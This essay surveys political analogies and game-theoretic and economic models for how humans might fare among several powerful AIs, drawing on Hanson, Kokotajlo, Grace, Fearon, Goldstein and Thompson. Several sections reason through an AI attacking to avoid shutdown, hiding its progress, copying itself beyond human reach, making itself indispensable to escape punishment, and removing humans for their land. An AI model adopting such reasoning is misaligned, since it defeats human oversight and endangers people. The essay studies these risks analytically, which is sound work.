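# What decides which political analogy fits humanity's position among powerful AIs

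## The question, and the political positions humans might occupy

Much writing about advanced AI is about what would happen if one system became stronger than everyone else together. But several AI systems could instead become very strong at about the same time and hold one another in check. Here, an AI power means an AI system, or a group of them acting as one, that is strong enough that the others must take it into account. In a world of several AI powers, humans would probably be the weaker party. Writers usually compare that position to examples from political history or zoology, such as small states, colonised tribes, retired people living on their savings, or gorillas. These comparisons imply fates ranging from a comfortable old age to extinction. Which one fits depends on what the weaker party can do to the powers or for them, what rules the powers keep, and how the powers relate to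 one another.

### Hanson's retirees and Kokotajlo's prophet

The economist Robin Hanson made the hopeful comparison in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. He had just attended a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, and he thought they had missed the big picture. He argued that if you had to move to another country, you would look for people you liked, cheap goods, and a place where "predation was kept in check", rather than consult a survey of the inhabitants' values. While robots are not vastly more capable than people, the two can trade, and humans should want partners who are as productive and law-abiding as possible. Once robots are vastly more capable, humans have few skills to sell and resemble people choosing a country to retire in, so almost everything depends on whether the robots respect human property. Hanson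 is hopeful because he expects robots to need law to keep the peace among themselves. If the same law covers humans, their savings should buy a good life in a very rich world.

Commenters objected that the robots might exterminate everyone. Hanson answered the next day, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, that a majority can always agree in principle to rob or kill some small group, and that people today could do it to retirees. But organising such an attack is hard, so the victims must be rich enough to make it worthwhile. A first success also makes the next attack easier, which gives each attacker reason to fear being the next victim. And a group with ties throughout society hears of the plot early and can retaliate against the plotters or suggest other victims. Hanson conceded that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture.

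The retirees are weaker evidence than they look, because people also empathize with them. Katja Grace, who partly came round to Hanson's view in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, pointed out that a society might leave its elderly in peace out of respect for law or out of empathy, and that an AI could lack the empathy.

The best-known analogy on this subject comes from a 2019 reply on LessWrong, a discussion forum. Wei Dai had argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AIs might merge into a single agent with combined goals, in which case they would need no law among themselves and humans would have none to share. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, replied with a historical analogy, which he repeated in the comments on *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). He observed that the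 Europeans fought each other constantly but still divided up much of the world more or less peacefully. He imagined "a Hansonian prophet in a native american tribe" advising his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and "rely on the same balance of power". Kokotajlo wrote that the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong", and that rival AIs would likewise find a way to cut humans out of their deals.

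In the 2022 thread a sceptic, apparently Hanson, accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had compared the AIs with humans ganging up on horses. The sceptic answered that horses did not build humans, and that no human began life in the service of a particular horse. Kokotajlo responded with a story about an island called Atlantis, whose cliffs make invasion impossible and whose religion forbids the natives to understand European ideas, a ban that stands for human inability to keep up with AI research. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European craftsmen and managers, on terms the Atlanteans choose. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber them 100 to 1 and run the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans should fear for their rights and their lives long before then. The story proves nothing about AI, but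 it shows a weakness in the argument from integration, because ties to everyone else protect a group only while everyone else still has some use for those ties.

The history behind the prophet is less one-sided than Kokotajlo presented it. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites the argument that Indigenous peoples still held most of North America far into the 1800s, largely because they could set one empire against another. Spain, France, Britain and the others each needed Indigenous alliance, trade and legitimacy. Their rivalry protected Indigenous peoples for two centuries, even though the empires did not honour their treaties. That protection ended after 1815, when Britain had abandoned its native allies in the peace of Ghent and Spain had given up Florida, which left the nations east of the Mississippi with in effect one power to negotiate with. A prophet who recommended the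 balance of power in 1650 would therefore have given sound advice for a century and a half. He would still have been wrong about the law, and the tribe could not have controlled when his advice stopped working.

### What a balance of power protects

In a balance of power, no power can dominate because the others would combine or resist. Suppose three powers hold 40, 35 and 25 units of strength. None can beat the other two together. If the strongest absorbed the weakest, it would have 65 units, so the middle power has a strong reason to step in before that happens.

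The example can also include a people with almost no strength of its own, on land worth another 10 units. If the strongest power seizes all of it, that power's share of the total rises from 40 to about 45 per cent, and its rivals object. If the three powers divide the land 4, 3.5 and 2.5, their shares don't change, so none of them has a reason to resist in self-defence. The balance preserves only the ratio between the powers, and a people outside it benefits only when the powers cannot agree on a division. Two AIs could likewise agree on who owns what between them and leave human property out of the agreement.

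Law requires more than balance because, as Grace describes it, a very large group must commit in advance to side with whoever is losing in any smaller conflict, so a victim's own strength hardly matters. The arrangement lasts as long as a majority, weighted by power, keeps the commitment. Grace thought an obvious dividing line was particularly dangerous. If everyone can see where the law might stop applying, would-be attackers can count on one another without conspiring, and they can expect the attack to stop at that line. This largely removes the fear of being next, on which Hanson relied. The line between humans and AIs is about as obvious as a line can be, so Grace hoped for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures that would blur it.

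*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) proposes deliberately building a protective majority, a "Leviathan" of AIs that would cooperate, with human help, against any AI trying to seize control. Hendrycks adds that the Leviathan would be useless if one agent were more powerful than the rest combined.

That may well be how things turn out. The philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein model the contest with three lengths of time: AT, which the leading AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack; DT, which a second AI needs to prepare a defence; and LT, the lag by which the second trails the first. A single AI prevails when

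AT < LT + DT.

With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and the same defence time, the probability of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. The paper's provisional estimates favour long lags and slow defences, so by those estimates the survival of several AI powers is far from assured.

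They nevertheless think humans should hope for several powerful AIs rather than one. If each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values, a single winner has only that chance of taking humanity's side, while about a tenth of a large population would. Humans might keep some influence even among misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, as small states do in coalitions. The one-in-ten arithmetic assumes that the chances are independent. Kokotajlo doubts that they are, because the AIs may be copies of one base model or products of similar training, in which case rival factions might never form.

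### Whose powers they are

If the AI powers act for themselves, every human is outside the balance of power, including billionaires and presidents, and humanity has one political position or at most a few.

Or they might serve particular states and firms. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) considers this likely because states seeking to expand their international influence will commission the most powerful systems. A few humans would then have a place in the balance of power through their AIs, but most of humanity would be left out. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds "get to decide almost everything". He also said that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". Until now, rulers have needed soldiers,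 taxpayers and workers, and this need gives ordinary people part of their bargaining power. AIs would remove that need whether or not they were obedient.

When humans direct the AIs, people outside the balance have one advantage, which is that the insiders grew up under the same laws, have relatives among the outsiders, and may care what becomes of them. The two cases can also overlap, since a state may believe it directs an AI that in fact pursues other ends. The positions below apply to both cases, and "power" means either an AI acting for itself or an AI together with the people it obeys.

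### The positions

- A great power defends itself and takes part in the balance on its own account. Humans in this position would go on governing themselves and would have a say in everything large.
- A recognised small state is a weak member that survives because rules and costs deter attack. It keeps its home and its government and gives way on the big questions.
- A buffer state is a weak state lying between two rival powers, each of which would rather leave it alone than see the other take it. It lives as long as the rivalry does, and often not that long, since buffer states have died more often than other states.
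- A protectorate is a weak party that one power defends in exchange for its autonomy. Humans would be safe from the other powers and would take orders from their protector. If the protector fell or lost interest, they would be exposed.
- A subject labour force is a people without rights whom the powers keep alive for what they produce. It survives at whatever standard of living suits its masters, until something cheaper does the work.
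- A displaced people loses its land, and often its life, because the powers want the land and have no use for the labour. This needs no hatred: *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares it to someone removing an ant colony from the front lawn.
- A protected reserve is a powerless population that the powers leave alone because sparing it is cheap and someone mildly values it. Humans would live on, in numbers and places that others chose.
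- A propertied class without force consists of owners who cannot defend their property and keep it only while others obey the rules. These are Hanson's retirees. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarising a conversation with Hanson for Econlib, described a future in which cheap machine labour drives wages down to subsistence for humans and robots alike, while humans go on consuming well above that level.

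None of these positions protects humans from being harmed by accident when the powers fight. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that in a long and inconclusive war among AIs, humanity could be a civilian casualty even if many of the AIs were friendly.

### The features that separate them

Grace begins from a simple rule for when a stronger creature gains by taking a human's property. Let V be what the property is worth to the taker, C the cost of taking it, and H the value of anything the human might produce with it. Taking pays when

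V − C > H.

As AI becomes cheaper and more efficient, V rises, because the taker can do more with the land or energy than its owner could, and H looks small by comparison. Grace adds that the rule describes one AI dealing with one person. When there are many of each, C also includes how the others react, which depends on rules and on who counts.

Capacity to impose costs is the weaker party's own ability to harm an attacker by fighting, sabotage or refusing to cooperate, and it raises C.

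Economic usefulness is what the powers gain from the weaker party's continued work. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses it to argue that a misaligned AI would often steal only part of what humans make. A ruler with a stake in its subjects' future output (an "encompassing interest") takes less now, because ruined subjects would produce nothing later.

The cost of elimination is everything a power would spend, risk or lose by destroying the weaker party, including the effects of the victim's resistance, the lost output and any punishment by other powers. The cost of keeping is the resources and delay a power accepts by leaving the weaker party alive. The weaker party's survival depends on which cost is larger, even when both are tiny, as they are for a reserve.

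Recognition as a member means that the powers treat a party as able to hold rights and make agreements among them. Shared norms are the limits that the powers observe even when they would gain from breaking them. Either can easily exist without the other. European states observed many rules towards one another but applied few of them to the peoples they colonised, and a recognised member gains little from its standing if the norms among members are weak.

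Rivalry is a feature of the powers rather than of the weaker party, so it is separate from these five features, but it changes how much they matter. A small fighting force that would be negligible against united powers can tip a contest between equal ones. Useful workers get better terms when they can move themselves or their output to a rival power. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes the result as a "market for theft", in which an AI that takes too much drives its humans away and lowers its own future income. Rivalry can also do harm. If, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, AIs that do not put power first lose influence to those that do, then each power sacrifices more by keeping humans, because every hectare and kilowatt it leaves to them weakens it against its rivals.

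In the table, "high" means the position requires enough of the feature to affect what the powers do, "low" means the position occurs where the feature is absent, and "irrelevant" means the position can occur with or without it. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Position | Capacity to impose costs | Economic usefulness | Cost of elimination, relative to cost of keeping | Recognition as a member | Shared norms | Rivalry among the powers |
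|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | high | irrelevant | high | high | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Recognised small state | high | irrelevant | high | high | high | irrelevant |
| Buffer state | low | irrelevant | high | irrelevant | irrelevant | high |
| Protectorate | low | irrelevant | high | low | irrelevant | high |
| Subject labour force | low | high | high | low | low | irrelevant |
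| Displaced people | low | low | low | low | low | irrelevant |
| Protected reserve | low | low | high | low | irrelevant | low |
| Propertied class without force | low | low | high | high | high | irrelevant |

A small state's capacity counts as high if attacking it would do the attacker more harm than good, even if the small state would certainly lose the war. Rivalry between powers is irrelevant to displacement because powers have displaced peoples both while fighting one another and after one had won.

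Hanson's retirees and the prophet's tribe after 1815 are more alike in the table than their fates suggest. Both are too weak to resist, and the powers don't need the labour of either. They differ in recognition and norms. Eliminating the retirees would also do the powers more harm, but only because others enforce the rule against it. Hanson expects the AIs' law to cover humans because humans will have lived under it with them from the start, while Kokotajlo expects it to exclude humans, as the law of the European nations excluded the tribe.

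## Capacity to impose costs

A people without legal protection can still be safe if attackers would lose more than they gained. Political scientists have a simple model of what two hostile parties can expect from fighting and from settling, which also implies an upper limit on how much a weak party can keep by threatening to resist.

### The bargaining range

War destroys things the two sides could have divided. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states fight anyway. He imagined two people dividing $100. They can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

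Now let the two parties be an AI power and humanity, and let everything they dispute add up to 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. The war costs the AI c_A and humans c_H, both measured as shares of the total. The AI therefore expects p − c_A from fighting, and humans expect 1 − p − c_H. If x is the AI's share in a peaceful settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war when

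p − c_A < x < p + c_H.

Suppose the AI has a 90 per cent chance of winning a conflict (p = 0.9), and fighting would lose each side 5 per cent of what is at stake. The AI will settle for anything above 85 per cent, and humans will concede anything up to 95 per cent, so a settlement leaves humans with between 5 and 15 per cent.

Suppose instead that p = 0.999 and c_A = 0.0001. The AI will reject any share below 99.89 per cent, which leaves humans at most 0.11 per cent. If war would cost humans more than 0.1 per cent of the total, they would rather give up everything in dispute than fight, so they may get nothing.

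In general, humans can keep at most (1 − p) + c_A, their chance of winning plus the cost they can inflict. If they have no chance of winning, only c_A remains. An AI that could exterminate everyone at a certain cost has no selfish reason to concede more than that cost to avoid doing so, and it may well concede less. If the AI can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, humans get the bottom of the range, which is what fighting would have been worth to them.

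This ceiling matters less to a party that owns little. Suppose a small state holds 5 per cent of the total and a neighbour holds the other 95. The neighbour would have a 99 per cent chance of winning a war, but the war would cost it 6 per cent of the total. It expects 93 per cent from attacking and already has 95, so it leaves the small state alone. A recognised small state can survive on deterrence in this way. Humans would start from the opposite position, since they own nearly everything today. If AIs had a 90 per cent chance of winning a war that would cost them 5 per cent of the total, humans would have to hand over at least 85 per cent to avoid it.

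### A peaceful settlement can still be a bad one

The range starts from what each side would get in a war, and a war could leave humans with much less than they have now. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models when an agreement leaves people at least as well off as they were before AI existed. In his worked version, AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, so people need only 1/s of the resources to live as well as before. He proves that if the AI no longer needs anything from humans and does not care about them, an acceptable deal can leave them better off than before only if they could destroy more than 1/s of the AI's potential output. If AI makes land and energy ten times as productive, for example, humans must be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce.

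Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that this fraction shrinks as the AI becomes more capable, because a given amount of damage is a smaller part of a larger output. But greater productivity also shrinks the share that humans need. If both fell at the same rate, humans would be in no worse a position. His pessimistic conclusion holds only if the AI's output grows faster than the good that people can get from the same resources. That is plausible, since there is probably a limit to how well a person can live on a hectare, and a much higher limit to how much computing an AI can fit on one.

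What the two sides are dividing also matters a great deal. *Agenda*, a proposal for trading with partially misaligned AIs, describes an AI that is almost sure it could take over and offers humans 0.1 per cent of the reachable universe to avoid the small risk of failure. The proposal treats this as a catastrophic failure of alignment, but one in which negotiating "salvages something". A thousandth of the reachable universe would be far more than humanity has ever owned. But an AI that is still building its first power stations and factories will be bargaining over the Earth, and a similar share of the Earth's land, 0.11 per cent, is an area about the size of Tunisia. Putting everyone there would mean about 50,000 people per square kilometre.

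### Punishing theft

An AI power might prefer to take one thing at a time. The simplest game in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* covers this case. A misaligned AI wants zinc that humans own, and it can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can either let it keep the zinc or take it back and punish the AI by fining it, capping its electricity and computing, or cutting off its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if humans punish it for stealing.

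Humans move second, so the AI has to predict what they will do. Let H be the harm they suffer from an unpunished theft and C what they lose by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. If C < H, they will punish, so the AI trades. If C > H, they will accept the theft, so the AI steals. For example, if the stolen zinc was worth 100 to its owners and they would lose 30 by cutting off the AI's data centre, the threat is credible. If hospitals and banks run on the same data centre and cutting it off would lose them 300, the threat isn't credible. The AI's preferences are the same in both cases. An AI could therefore make itself safe from punishment by becoming hard to do without.

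The game treats humanity as one person who loses from both the theft and the punishment. In practice, the company that would lose revenue by shutting down an AI may not be the one that lost the zinc. The game also has only one round. If humans lose 10 from each theft and would lose 30 from each punishment, they will let every theft pass, and after ten thefts they will have lost 100.

A party that expects more thefts has a reason to punish the first one even at a loss. Fearon similarly argues that small states and groups sometimes fight an enemy they cannot beat in order to become known as hard to subdue. His examples are Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. Humans could build such a reputation only if they were still able to fight after the first conflict.

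A threat of punishment also has to depend on what the AI does. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that humans might shut down even if it cooperates. The AI earns a reward r in every period while it runs, and it values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If it cooperates, it faces a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in each period, and its future is worth about 50r. If it seizes control, it takes a one-time loss and is then safe from shutdown, which is worth 99r minus that loss. Attacking is therefore better for the AI unless the loss exceeds about 49 periods of reward. The model makes attacking more attractive by assuming that it always succeeds, but less attractive by assuming that the AI gains only safety from victory.

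If the risk of shutdown fell to 0.1 per cent, cooperation would be worth about 91r, and a cost of about 8 periods of reward would be enough to deter an attack. With no risk of shutdown, the AI would have no reason to attack in this model. The ability to shut an AI down gives humans leverage if the AI believes good behaviour will keep it running, but it gives the AI a reason to attack if the AI expects to be shut down eventually whatever it does.

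### Why a bargain may fail

Saklakov concludes that peace cannot be stable if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, because humans would foresee the attack and try to shut the AI down first. Fearon's puzzle is why the two sides would fight at all, since even a side that gains from war could gain more from a settlement that avoids the damage. Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational parties might still fail to reach a settlement. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both are unusually likely between humans and AIs.

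One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.9, but humans put the figure at 0.6, and the costs are still 0.05 each. The AI will leave humans at most 15 per cent, but humans think war is worth 35 per cent to them, so no split is acceptable to both.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such mistakes. Nobody knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. Humans and AIs have never fought a war that could serve as a guide, and developers understand little of how their systems reach decisions. People who think of AIs as permanently docile tools will put their own chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate about.

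An AI could correct the mistake by showing what it can do, but that may destroy its advantage. If the advantage is an unknown flaw in power station software, engineers will repair the flaw once they see it. Fearon describes the same difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders underrated Japan's army and had no reason to believe Japanese claims about it. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made the plan less likely to work. *Agenda* adds that if a misaligned AI reveals that it is misaligned in order to negotiate, humans may turn it off.

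The other reason is that one side may be unable to make any promise it will still want to keep later. This can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. Suppose control over everything in dispute is worth 1 this year, and each later year is worth 90 per cent of the one before, so the whole future is worth 10. The AI would have a 0.5 probability of winning a war this year, and a 0.9 probability from next year on. Fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the value of the whole future.

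If humans fight now, they can expect 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If they wait, the AI can dictate terms from next year and leave them 5 per cent of each year's stakes, worth 0.45 in total. Even if the AI gave them all of this year's stakes, they would end up with only 1.45, so they attack.

Both sides would have preferred to split the stakes equally for ever, which is worth 5 to each. But from next year the AI could demand 95 per cent, and humans would have to give in. Nothing the AI says this year can change that. In Fearon's account, the declining side in such a war fears the peace it would have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

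Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow quickly and sometimes in jumps. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational parties may be able to bargain through a gradual change but not a sudden one. His historical examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Some disputes are also hard to settle because any settlement would shift power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, while letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans. Goldstein compares these disputes to the one over the Golan Heights, where whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage.

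A large first-strike advantage makes matters worse. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked by surprise but only 0.3 if humans did. If fighting costs each side 0.05, the AI needs at least 85 per cent to prefer peace, but humans would rather attack than let it have more than 35 per cent. Fearon doubts that states have often faced anything so extreme. Shutdown might come close, because an AI cannot retaliate once humans have switched it off, but is very hard to switch off once it has copied itself to computers they do not control. Backup copies would give the AI less reason to fear a surprise shutdown, but they would also remove most of the human threat.

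Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks models like his aren't useful for far stronger AIs, which could harm humans with almost no harm to themselves, as people do when they step on anthills. The calculations still hold in that case, but they imply that the weaker side can gain very little by bargaining.

### What humans can withhold or damage

Humans can currently threaten an AI because it runs on equipment that people build, power and guard.

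- **Electricity.** An operator can cut the power to a data centre, or a government can cap what it uses. This threat weakens if AIs come to manage the grid or own their own power stations. It also becomes expensive to carry out as people depend more on the services that the data centre provides, for the reason given in the zinc game.
- **Chips.** Humans could stop making advanced chips or refuse to deliver them. The chips already in place would go on working, so an embargo limits an AI's growth without threatening what it has. An AI would need mines, chemical plants and factories of its own to escape this dependence, which may make chips one of the last levers to go. Mohseni names robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing as one of two things that would end AI's dependence on people. The other is AI that can do all the work humans do.
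- **Data centres.** Owners can shut these down, and armies can bomb them. Goldstein points out that they may stand inside cities, so that an attack on the AI would kill a great many people. He revives an idea of the physicist Leo Szilard, who suggested in 1955 that enemies publish "price lists" for the damage they would do in return for an attack. A list for AIs might match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. It would deter an AI only while the AI had clusters that it could not afford to lose.
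- **Armed force.** Biological and chemical weapons may be useless against software, and Goldstein doubts that nuclear weapons would frighten it more than other weapons do. Conventional forces can destroy buildings and cables, provided that soldiers and their equipment still follow human orders. As armies hand targeting, supply and communications to AIs, each system they hand over may be lost twice, because humans can no longer use it and the AI can. In the bargaining model, p rises and c_A falls together.

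These threats work only if people can agree to carry them out, and most would hurt those who did. They are also strongest now, while AIs still depend on people for nearly everything. A government that saw its position weakening would therefore have the same reason to act early as the declining side in Fearon's model, and an AI that understood this would have a reason to hide its progress. For cases where the sanctions fail, *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes protections that do not require humans to hurt the AI: people may be able to flee to a rival, a ruler has an interest in taxing people rather than ruining them, and nobody can steal goods that people have not yet made.

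### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026. The pauses are evidence that developers can still stop their systems, and that they will when stopping seems less harmful to them than continuing.

They are much weaker evidence about an AI that resists. A company pauses training by stopping jobs on computers it controls, which is easy unless the AI has prepared for it. An AI that wanted to keep running could behave well until it had copies elsewhere or its customers could not manage without it. A training pause is also a mild punishment, since it deletes nothing and does not stop a rival company from training its own models.

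## Economic usefulness

A people too weak to deter an attack may still survive because it produces something a stronger power wants. Economists have modelled when a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects will let them keep part of what they produce. With small changes, the same models show when he would be better off without his subjects.

### Why a thief might not take everything

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China, taxing people heavily and keeping much of the money. Yet most people ruled by one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought. To explain this, Olson (1993) argues in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, and people who expect to lose everything produce very little. A "stationary bandit", who controls one territory and keeps other thieves out, collects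 more over time by taking only part of what people produce. He also gains by preventing murder, because murder reduces the number of people who can pay taxes.

The strength of this encompassing interest depends on the ruler's share of what people produce. If he collects a third of any increase in national income, he will spend money on roads or irrigation as long as each dollar raises that income by at least three dollars.

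Such a ruler still takes as much as he can. Suppose people would produce 100 units if nobody taxed them, and each percentage point of tax lowers their output by 1 unit. The ruler does best with a tax of 50 per cent, at which people produce 50 units and he takes 25. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. But ranchers also decide how many cattle to keep and when to slaughter them, so a rancher's stake in the herd does little to protect any one animal.

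*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questions whether real rulers behave this way. Much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximising business, and the post gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. An AI built to produce as much of something as possible might fit Olson's assumption better than either man did, but it would benefit from human output only to the extent that humans helped it produce that thing.

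### Taxing or taking everything

The economist Henry Thompson applies Olson's idea to AI in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. The model assumes that humans can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival. If the AI takes everything they have, it gets S at once. People then have little reason to work, so it gets only a small amount, s, in each later period. If it taxes them instead, it gets T in every period.

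The AI values income in the next period at a fraction δ of the same income now. Taxing for ever is therefore worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI will tax if

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

If S = 100, T = 30 and s = 5, the AI taxes when δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. At a δ of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and taking everything is worth 145. At a δ of 0.5, taxing is worth only 60 and taking everything is worth 105, so the AI takes everything.

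Thompson expects AIs to be patient, because software with backups doesn't age. He therefore warns against a proposal to give AIs short-term goals to make them less inclined to seek power or resist shutdown. If such an AI became powerful anyway, it would have no reason to leave people anything. A patient AI might even commit to a fixed tax rate, since people invest more when they know how much they will keep.

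But a patient AI may not expect to keep its subjects. Olson points out that a ruler who expects to fall soon will seize any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in the time he has left. Suppose an AI cares about the future as much as the present, but has a 30 per cent chance in each period of losing its humans to a rival or being replaced by a newer model. Its effective δ is then 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.74, so it takes everything.

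### When replacing people pays more

In Thompson's model, the AI has no way to use the land and energy without the people. Humans who have lost everything stay where they are and keep producing a little.

Changing that assumption reverses the result. The following calculation extends Thompson's model and is not in his paper. Suppose the AI takes 100 in the first period, removes the humans, and then uses its own machines to earn 40 a period from their land and energy. Taxing the humans would have earned it 30 a period. Replacement earns more in every period, so the AI does better by replacing humans than by taxing them, however patient it is.

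Replacement would probably be expensive at first. If removing the people and building the machines costs 500, the AI loses 400 in the first period and earns 40 in each later period. At a δ of 0.9, taxation is worth 300 and replacement −40, so the AI keeps the humans. At 0.99, taxation is worth 3,000 and replacement 3,560, so it removes them. The AI prefers replacement once δ exceeds about 0.977. Patience protects humans from plunder in Thompson's model, but here it makes an AI more willing to pay the one-off cost of replacing them.

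In the paper's conclusion, Thompson considers a similar but distinct case, in which a self-sufficient AI does not want human resources but harms people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that humans could bribe such an AI to stop if the terms were easy enough to define and enforce, and argues that greater harm would give them more incentive to find a way.

Humans could try the same thing with an AI that wants their land. In the example, they would have to pay it more than 40 a period. If they produce 100 a period, they could pay 41 and live on the remaining 59. People who know that the alternative is removal may accept a tax that would otherwise make them work less. But the threat of removal doesn't make them any richer, so if the AI's machines could earn 150 a period from the land, humans could not match that even by handing over everything they produced.

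### Getting paid in advance

Thompson's last model covers an AI that has only one chance to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same people. Such an AI has no stake in what those people produce later. Thompson adapts the model from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

Humans first choose how much to produce, and the AI then responds. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough to live on, there is little to steal, and the AI can either ignore them or pay in advance for goods. Suppose the goods are worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and it could earn 40 now by ignoring humans and working on something else. It will pay in advance if it values income at delivery at least 80 per cent as much as income now.

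The threat that people will produce less has an advantage over the threat of cutting off an AI's electricity, because people don't have to organise it. Anyone who expects to lose whatever surplus they build up has their own reason to produce little.

In the model, though, the AI can steal goods but can't force anyone to work. An AI that could force people to work would not need to pay them. Humans in the model also always deliver what they owe, because the work is no burden to them. If the work were hard and they had little for the AI to seize, they might do better to take the payment and not deliver. An AI that foresaw this would not pay in advance. The AI in the model also leaves people alone if it finds the terms unattractive, but an AI that wanted their land might not.

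### Why humans don't trade with ants

All of these models assume that humans can produce something an AI wants. A common objection to the idea that a powerful AI would trade with people instead of killing them is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this objection gets the reason people don't trade with ants wrong.

Ants could do many useful jobs, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, chasing pests off crops and checking walls for smoke. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar, so $5 a day might be enough to hire them. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than that.

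On this account, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise to pay them. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. If people could offer ants honey in the garden in exchange for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain. AIs can already talk to people, so the communication obstacle would not stop them from trading.

Grace concedes that AIs will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and that humans would then be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans. But she argues that this may not happen at the same time as AIs become very powerful, and that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way.

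An offer to leave is worth little to a people with nothing else to sell. A power will not pay people more to leave than it would spend on removing them, so the damage they can do limits what they can get, and they have to give up their land in return.

Ants seem worth employing partly because they eat so little. The food, land and energy that keep one person alive could instead run many computers, so an AI would have to compare a person's work with what those computers could do.

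### Comparative advantage

In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin connect the comparison of humans to ants with opportunity cost. Even a superintelligence would have limited resources, and those it used for one job would be unavailable for others. It might therefore leave some work to humans even if it could do all of it better.

Economists call this comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 machine designs or refine 100 tonnes of zinc in a day, while a person can produce one design or refine one tonne. The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 designs for each tonne it refines, while the person gives up only one. If the AI trades 5 designs for each tonne of zinc instead, it saves 5 designs per tonne, and the person gets 5 designs a day instead of one. Thompson relies on this argument to explain why a superintelligence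 would have anyone to tax.

The gain from trade can still be too small to live on. The AI will never pay more than 10 designs for a tonne of zinc, because it can refine a tonne itself by making 10 fewer designs. If a day's food costs 20 designs, a person working full-time will starve. If the AI learns to refine 1,000 tonnes a day, it will give up only one design per tonne, and the person will gain nothing from trading. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* wrote that comparative advantage identifies who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid".

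Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models how pay would change as computing grows. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Some jobs, probably including food and energy production, are bottlenecks, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless more of that work gets done. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, can stay at the same level without limiting the rest of the economy.

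Restrepo shows that AIs would work in all the bottleneck jobs, even though comparative advantage might seem to imply that they would leave some to humans. If AIs produced all the energy and humans all the food, energy would become ever more plentiful while food stayed scarce, so AIs would start producing food as well. Humans might go on farming beside them, but no worker could earn more than it would cost to do the same job with a computer. If an hour of nursing takes 1,000 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise produce something worth two cents, a nurse can earn at most $20 an hour.

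In the economy described in Restrepo's "We Won't Be Missed", labour's share of income falls towards zero as computing grows. The paper cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second, and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54. Even at 10^18 operations each, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10^26 of the total. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy Restrepo describes nobody would notice.

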